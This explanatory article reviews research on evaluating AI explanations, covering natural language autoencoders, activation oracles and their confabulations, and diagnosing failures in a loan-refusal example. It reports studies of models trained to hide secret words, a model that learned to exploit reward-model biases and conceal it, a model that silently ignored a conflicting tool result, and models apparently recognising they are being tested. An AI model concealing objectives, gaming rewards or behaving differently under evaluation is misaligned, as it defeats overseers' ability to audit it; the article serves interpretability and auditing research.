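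The objective doesn't require the description to be in readable English. The researchers kept the descriptions readable by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. During the main training, they also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from its initial style. In some early runs without the summaries, reconstruction improved while the descriptions turned into garbled text.

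### How a false description can succeed

*Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic's public introduction, calls an explanation good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". Šekrst and Geld object that this tests only whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, which a false description can also do.

Suppose the verbaliser wrote "low income" whenever an activation represented high debt, and the reconstructor learned to turn "low income" back into high debt. Reconstruction would be perfect, but the description would mislead anyone who read it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such private codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French before reconstruction. Reconstruction scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

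False detail is a more likely problem. For example, a description might say that the applicant "missed her March payment on a car loan" when the application mentions a missed payment but neither the month nor the car. The true part may be enough to rebuild most of the activation. The invented part may not make the reconstruction any less accurate, and may even improve it by pointing the reconstructor towards consumer debt.

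True information can also go unrewarded. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an activation that points up, down, left or right with equal probability. If the activation and the reconstructor's guess are both arrows of length 1, the squared distance between them is 0 if they match, 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they are opposite. Without a description, the reconstructor can guess "left" and have an average error of 2. If the description truthfully says "horizontal", a guess of "left" has an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the average is still 2 even though the description has ruled out half the possibilities.

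### How many claims the text supports

Lek and colleagues tested the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open-weight models. They had a language model split each description into separate claims and compare them with the text that the described model had processed up to that point. Depending on the NLA, between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. In one text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of a man named Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description called him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

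The same descriptions still carried a lot of information. Another language model, given only a description, picked the passage's true continuation from ten candidates more than 96% of the time. The invented names suggest how both results are possible. A description that includes "his real last name is" followed by the wrong name can still be a good guide to what kind of text comes next.

These figures don't show that most claims misdescribe the model's internal states. A network may represent something that isn't yet in the text, such as a word it is about to write, and a description that correctly reported this would count as unsupported. But this can't explain the three wrong names given for one man.

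Longer training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they stayed about as common throughout. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open-weight models, unsupported claims and writing faults became more common as reconstruction improved. The two teams used different models and checkers, so both findings could be right. Lek and colleagues then replaced the reconstruction test with one that also rewards descriptions for ruling out possibilities, like "horizontal" above. Descriptions kept much of their gain in usefulness, and confabulation increased less.

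Readers can reduce the risk by giving more weight to the kinds of claims that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found more reliable. Claims about a passage's general theme were true more often than names, quotations and other details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. On average, removing a true claim damaged reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. These checks all concern claims about the text, and nobody has an equivalent record for claims about what the model was planning or why.

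### Identifying an activation and telling true from false

A description can identify its activation without helping a reader tell a true account of that activation from a false one. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, expects this of NLAs because their training doesn't require a description to rule anything out. For example, if only one of many applications involves a missed payment on a car loan, a description that mentions the missed payment will identify that application's activation even if every other detail is wrong.

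An auditor usually needs to answer a specific question, such as whether the model represented the applicant's race. She could train a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation with a threshold. But the classifier gives only a score, and unlike the NLA, it requires someone to think of the question beforehand and collect labelled examples.

Denamganaï tested how well one of the released NLAs identifies activations and separates true claims from false ones, using the NLA's own reconstructor as the judge. The judge ranked the NLA's description of an activation above descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent copy of the description with one claim made false, the judge ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With just 35 of these pairs, that result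 is statistically compatible with guessing.

The judge had an advantage over any human reader because it could compare each description with the real activation. The falsehoods were also about facts in the conversation, which should be easier to judge than a model's intentions. However, the test treated the NLA's own description as the true one. These descriptions often contain errors, so some pairs may have consisted of two flawed descriptions.

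### Confidence and blind spots

Well-calibrated confidence scores would help show when a verbaliser is likely to be wrong. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model*, tested four activation oracles on Taboo models. The oracles named the secret word correctly in 17% to 65% of cases.

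The oracles' stated confidence was useless for judging whether an answer was right. One oracle gave 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one, and its average was higher when it was wrong. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better. By that measure, confidence was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. When the auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked better still. This made every oracle more accurate and more than doubled one oracle's accuracy.

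An auditor could supply such a list only if they already suspected what was wrong, for example that a loan model uses race, sex or age. Accuracy also depends on which layer the activations come from. One oracle was right 41% of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through the network, and 6% with activations from the middle.

Oracles can also learn not to report something. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the activations of a particular Taboo model made it worse at reporting on that model. The table shows their results for models that gave hints freely and had been fine-tuned only on Taboo.

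| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

A simple classifier could still find the secret word in the oracle's activations, but the oracle didn't write it. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training and so never helped to tell one training example from another. For models trained to refuse all requests for the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

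The study covered five words and one base model, so the size of the effect may differ in other cases. The result is still a good reason not to treat an oracle's failure to mention something as evidence that it is absent. An auditor can guard against this blind spot by using an oracle trained on the original model.

NLAs can miss information because they read activations from only one layer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that for six Taboo models, an NLA trained on layer 24 named the secret word more reliably when given activations from an earlier layer. A version that reads several layers at once picked up more of this early information and did about as well or better on other tests.

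### What these tools have found

Defenders of verbalisers can point to discoveries that started with a description. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which confirmed the hypothesis without relying on the descriptions.

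In another case, the researchers told Claude to use a tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this account, showing that the earlier answer influenced the output more strongly than the tool's result.

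Experiments can also test a description. As Claude began the second line of a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with the related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but only about half the time. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect.

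The most ambitious claim concerns whether a model recognises that it is being tested, in which case it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each of Claude's responses and counted a response as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, Claude never mentioned being tested. Two of 50 responses from ordinary programming sessions counted as aware, both from conversations about designing evaluations.

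The measure fell or stayed level when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, and it moved in the expected direction when they altered activations linked to being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that the measure would have done the same if the activations represented only that a prompt looked artificial. This is a fair objection to the claim that the model believes it is in a test, but the results are still evidence that Claude's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use when its answers give no sign of it.

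Finally, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a model with a hidden fault to investigate. Its developers had trained it on documents about a fictitious study of biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It had then learned to exploit those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. Agents with an NLA could find the underlying cause without seeing any training data. The researchers had not reliably observed this with earlier tools, and sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

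That success has limits. The NLA started as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights already contained the information about biases. An NLA trained on a later layer named individual biases but not their common cause. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they found the fictitious study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing.

However, an NLA doesn't have to start as a copy of the faulty model. A bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model, for example, could use an NLA made for the original. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a copy fine-tuned to play Taboo, and gave the difference to the original model's NLA. The descriptions revealed most of the secret words, even before the fine-tuned model generated any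 text. The method was worse than the best alternatives at detecting models that had been fine-tuned on harmful advice.

These Taboo results also show that verbalisers do more than guess the text around an activation, which is a common objection to them. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that descriptions of twelve Taboo models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. The models never write that word, so the descriptions must have drawn on the activations. At most positions, though, a reader would have learned nothing about the secret.

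The evidence supports using verbalisers to find hypotheses that someone then tests in another way. They take too much compute to use everywhere. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Someone has to choose which tokens to describe, and may leave out the important one.

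### Who can read the output

Sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs are mainly for specialists, who can inspect examples, notice a doubtful label and run an experiment. Anyone can type a question to an activation oracle, but the answer may be too vague to help. Torrielli and colleagues cite a study of safety tasks in which about half of one oracle's free-text answers were too generic to check.

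Anyone who reads English can follow an NLA description, although the writing gets worse as training continues. Judging whether it is accurate takes more than reading it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have the original transcript, descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and enough access to alter the model's activations. They look for recurring themes and then test what they find. A regulator who received only a single description could not check it in these ways.

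Anthropic announced NLAs as a way of turning Claude's "thoughts" into text, and some news outlets repeated the idea, although the technical paper was more carefully worded. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who accepted this idea might treat a description as the model's own testimony, or conclude that the model had done nothing wrong because no description looked suspicious.

Suppose a language model had reviewed the refused applicant's application, and she obtained a description of its activations that read: "Assessment of a borrower with repayment problems, probably a single mother, leading towards refusal." The first and last parts match what she already knows. The phrase "single mother" might reveal unlawful discrimination, or the verbaliser might have invented it. Someone could test for discrimination by changing her family circumstances in the application and seeing whether the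 decision changes, which requires only black-box access. If the decision changes, she has evidence of discrimination that doesn't depend on the description being true.

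## From 2023: finding which step failed

Suppose the refused applicant reads the bank's letter, stays in her job until her tenure no longer counts as short, and applies again. Her debt is still high and the missed payment is still on her record, so she scores 60 and the bank refuses her again. The second refusal doesn't show whether the bank calculated the wrong scores, wrote a misleading letter, or sent a sound letter that she misread, and each fault needs a different repair.

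### What each kind of test can detect

In *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Speith and Langer (2023) sort tests by which step each one examines in a chain that Langer and colleagues set out in 2021. The chain runs from information to satisfied interests.

| What the test examines | Examples | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Whether scores are true of the model; whether readers find an explanation detailed enough | Whether anyone understands the system better |
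| Understanding | Questions with known answers; readers' ratings of their own understanding | Whether the understanding helps anyone; whether the ratings are accurate |
| Final aim | Trust, or how well a person and a system perform together | Why the explanation worked |

Testing the final aim measures what people wanted from the explanation, but if the explanation fails, the test gives little indication of why. Success can also mislead, because an explanation may increase trust simply because its presence makes a decision look justified, even if nobody understands the system any better.

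Speith and Langer also sorted evaluation methods from an earlier review. Tests without participants mostly examined information, while studies with participants mostly examined understanding and final aims. They found no test of a final aim that worked without participants. This was a first look at the literature, but it suggests that a developer who runs only automatic tests will learn little about the later steps.

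*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) summarises a talk in which Speith reported finding nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations in 160 publications. Many of the properties had overlapping names. He urged researchers to specify whether they are testing understanding of the explanation, the output or the model. For example, if a letter gives a false account of the model, an applicant who can repeat it perfectly has understood the explanation but not the model.

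### Testing the parts and the whole

Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, propose testing explanations as engineers test software, at four levels:

- A unit test examines one component alone. The bank could run its Shapley code on a formula whose correct scores it already knows.
- An integration test examines components working together, such as the scores and the program that turns them into a letter.
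- A system test covers the whole process, from the application to the finished letter.
- An acceptance test examines whether the result meets people's needs, for instance whether applicants learn what would have got them the loan.

An extraction method can have several components, as LIME does. A developer who tests it only as a whole might not know which component to fix.

Sokol and Vogt separate an explanation's correctness, meaning whether it is true of the model, from the effectiveness of its delivery to people. The two can occur in four combinations:

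| | Effective | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The letter names the debt and the missed payment, and the applicant clears her debt | The bank sends its formula to someone who cannot read it |
| Incorrect | A clear letter gives short job tenure as the main reason, and the applicant waits | A garbled letter gives the same false reason, and the applicant ignores it |

An incorrect explanation is dangerous when it is effective, because people believe it and act on it, whereas a correct explanation that is ineffective wastes effort. The clear letter about job tenure could do well in a user study, since applicants would find it easy to follow and remember its main point, but improving the wording would only lead more of them to wait.

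Stumpf and colleagues therefore recommend checking that an explanation is technically sound before testing it on people. This order also saves money, because rerunning a calculation costs far less than rerunning a user study.

### What automatic metrics cover

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed metrics that evaluate explanations without human participants. They found 362 publications that proposed such metrics or variants of them and combined similar metrics into 41 groups.

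Eighteen groups measure fidelity (here meaning faithfulness), and three more partly measure it. Twelve measure plausibility. Only two measure coverage (whether a method can explain every case), two measure consistency (whether repeated runs agree), and one measures efficiency. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the neglected properties are easier to measure and so need fewer metrics. Fidelity has many metrics partly because researchers disagree about how to measure it. Few metrics of any kind have a threshold for a good result.

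Explanations in ordinary language have received little attention. The literature supports using only 2 of the 41 groups on them, although the reviewers think another 15 could be adapted. The review excludes human studies, so it can't show how well researchers test understanding.

The most common approach, which appeared in 119 publications, compares explanations with an answer presumed to be correct, such as the part of a picture that people marked as relevant. If the model relies on the background instead, a faithful explanation will get a poor score, and a developer may try to fix an explanation method that was working. A good score can also be uninformative. Many counterfactual methods search for the smallest change to the input, so judging them by the size of the change mostly confirms that the search worked.

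### Diagnosing the second refusal

An investigator has the bank's model, its table of Shapley values (measured against someone with no problems), its letter and the applicant's account of what she did. Three different faults could have led her to wait:

| Fault | Scores for debt, missed payment, tenure | Main reason in the letter | Test that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores | 15, 10, 35 | Short tenure | Recalculate the scores from the model |
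| Wrong narrative | 35, 15, 10 | Short tenure | Compare the letter with the table |
| Misreading | 35, 15, 10 | High debt | Ask what a longer tenure would have changed |

The wrong scores add up to 60, as the correct ones do, so checking the total would not expose them. But tenure adds 10 points for every applicant. When the investigator changes only the tenure, the model's score falls from 70 to 60. If tenure had contributed 35 points, the score would have fallen to 35. Comparing the letter with the table, as He and Martens do, would not reveal the error.

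If the narrative is wrong, recalculating the scores finds no error, but comparing the letter with the table shows that the letter lists tenure first and the table lists it third.

If the applicant misread the letter, checks of the scores and the letter will find no error. The letter correctly listed debt, the missed payment and tenure in that order, but she assumed that dealing with any one of them would be enough. Asking her for the main reason would not reveal the mistake, because she knows it was debt. The investigator must ask whether a longer tenure alone would have got her the loan. After a second refusal she knows the answer, so the investigator should also ask people who have just received similar letters.

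Even then, the reader may not be at fault. The letter did not include her score, the cut-off or the effect of a longer tenure, so she had to guess. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) offers a way to check whether an explanation contains enough information, by training programs to use it to predict what would happen if an input changed. With SHAP scores, the programs were right 52.5% to 64.9% of the time, depending on how many training examples they had, and did not clearly beat programs that had no explanation. Crowd workers using SHAP scores were right 41.4% of the time. If a trained program can't make the prediction from an explanation either, reading it more carefully is unlikely to help people.

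Another approach is to correct one step and see how much the final result improves. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) did this for a captioning system with three components. People corrected each component's output, and the measured improvement was 18% for visual detection, 3% for language generation and 27% for caption ranking. The bank could similarly add "A longer time in your job would not have been enough" to half its letters. If only the people who got that sentence answered correctly, the bank would know to change the letter.

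The investigator should also consider causes outside the explanation. The applicant may have understood the letter and waited because tenure was the only thing she could change. Or the bank may have changed its model. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) describes how people can follow advice and still be rejected because the data, the model or the pool of applicants has changed. To test whether a new model is to blame, the investigator can run the new application through the old one. The old model gives a score of 60, which was already a refusal, so a change of model can't explain why waiting didn't help her.

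Automatic diagnosis of such chains is still unreliable. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) planted faults in a system that answers questions through several rounds of searching. One diagnostic method located 91% of the failures caused at the first step and none of those caused at the second or third. Another located 51% of the failures caused at the first step, 25% at the second and 48% at the third. Across all 100 failures, the first method was right 39 times and the second 41 times. A method that nearly always picks the first step can therefore score about as well overall as one that sometimes finds later faults.

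### Tracing a faulty feature label

A low score for a label on one of a language model's internal features also doesn't show which step failed. The sparse autoencoder may have produced a feature with no clear meaning, or the language model that wrote the label may have missed the pattern.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, present a tool that helps specialists tell them apart in three stages:

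1. The specialist compares similar features in pairs. In one pair, one feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station", except for "state", which had a feature of its own. Each label was accurate, but the division between the features was arbitrary.
2. The specialist reads 20 passages that activate a feature and judges whether the labels fit them. Three language models supply labels, and each label has three automatic scores.
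3. If the labels don't fit, the specialist looks for what went wrong. A pattern that is visible in the passages but missing from the labels is the label writers' fault. If the passages have no coherent pattern, the fault lies with the autoencoder.

Three specialists each spent about two hours on 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9b, an open-weight language model. Each made between 138 and 168 judgements by hand, and classifiers trained on those judgements sorted the remaining features.

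| Category | Source of the fault | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Specialist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | None | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation (no coherent pattern) | Autoencoder | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Incoherent splitting (arbitrary division) | Autoencoder | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Missed syntax (such as parts of words) | Label writers | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context (such as topic or tone) | Label writers | 731 | 243 | 590 |

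All three attributed most failures to the autoencoder. If they are right, giving the label writers better instructions would fix only a small share of the failures, and developers should retrain the autoencoder first.

To check the results, one of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 233 features that at least one specialist had labelled by hand. They scored each method by macro-F1, which averages over the five categories and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1. Sorting by automatic scores alone got 0.36, individual specialists with their classifiers got 0.37 to 0.41, and all three specialists together got 0.62. The automatic method recognised 10% of noisy features and classed 58% of them as well explained.

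The combined result of 0.62 did not depend on the classifiers, because every feature in the check had a label from at least one specialist. The classifiers' own labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29, although the test features were unusually difficult. So the finding that most failures come from the autoencoder is more credible than the diagnosis of any particular feature. Even the total number of noisy features is a rough estimate, since the classifiers labelled nearly all of them.

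One specialist read the labels before the passages and later reversed three judgements. The two who read the passages first did not have this problem. An investigator at the bank could take the same precaution by working out the reasons for the refusal before reading the letter.

### How losses combine

Suppose the bank's scores are right in 90% of cases, its letters report the scores correctly in 95%, and readers draw the right inference in 70%. These figures are only illustrative. If the errors are independent, the share of cases in which every step succeeds is

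0.90 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.5985

or about 60%. Perfect letters would raise this only to 63%, and perfect scores to 66.5%. Raising the share of readers who draw the right inference to 90% would bring it to 77%, so the bank should work on that first, perhaps by giving readers clearer information.

Errors at different steps are often not independent, because a case that is difficult at one step may be difficult at the next. For example, when a refusal depends on a combination of facts, it is harder to divide the credit among them, describe the result and draw the right conclusion. The share of cases that succeed at every step would be 70% if the errors overlapped as much as possible, and 55% if they never fell on the same case. Researchers can avoid assuming independence by measuring each step only on cases where the earlier steps succeeded, then multiplying the success rates.

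Errors can also cancel out. Suppose the bank's table wrongly showed the missed payment as lowering the applicant's risk. A language model might reverse the effect because it defied common sense, and the resulting letter would be true. A comparison with the table would then flag the letter as wrong. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* lists such "non-monotonic error propagation", where improving one component can make the final result worse, as one reason it is hard to assign blame. The bank should therefore test the whole process again after repairing one component.

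### Whether the steps can be tested apart

Testing each step separately assumes that someone can judge the extracted information without considering its audience. A critic can object that the audience determines what should be extracted.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) supports this objection by comparing two loan rules. In the loan example, suppose one bank refuses only people with both high debt and a missed payment, while another refuses anyone with either. When an applicant with both is compared with someone who has neither, each fact has a Shapley value of 0.5 for the decision at both banks. But she needs to remove only one problem to get a loan from the first bank, and both to get one from the second. The scores are correct, but neither bank could use them alone to write a letter telling her what to do.

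The best version of a method can also depend on the reader's purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) used real loan data to compare two versions of SHAP values, which fill in missing inputs differently. Simulated applicants changed their inputs to the average value one at a time, starting with the input scored as most important. Their predicted risk of default fell much further when the scores came from the version that fills in missing inputs independently.

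*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) tests an explanation by assuming how the reader will act on its scores, such as by changing only the top-ranked input, and measuring how large a change is needed to reverse the decision. The result is only as reliable as that assumption, and the paper acknowledges that people's behaviour is very hard to predict.

The objection shows that someone has to choose the right question before extraction begins, and that a correct answer to the wrong question will pass a unit test. It does not show that correctness depends on the reader. If the question is how much a longer tenure would lower this applicant's score, the answer is 10 points whether the applicant, the loan officer or the regulator asks. A tester can check that figure separately, then use an acceptance test to find out whether the audience needed that question answered.

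The objection is more damaging to Sokol and Vogt's proposal for a library of tested, reusable components. They argue that a new algorithm for finding counterfactuals needs only technical tests, because researchers have already tested counterfactuals thoroughly with people. But *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found in a pilot study that widely used technical metrics did not match users' preferences. People often rejected a counterfactual because it changed one input more than they found acceptable. Preferences don't measure understanding, but they matter because people are unlikely to follow advice they have rejected.

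Readers may also assume more than a technical test checks. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that someone who receives a counterfactual may expect it to stay valid even if other facts about her change. This expectation holds for the loan model, where nobody without high debt scores more than 20 and nobody without a missed payment scores more than 40. With a complex model, the advice could stop working while she is following it. A technical test could check for this, but only if the tester knew that readers would rely on the advice staying valid.
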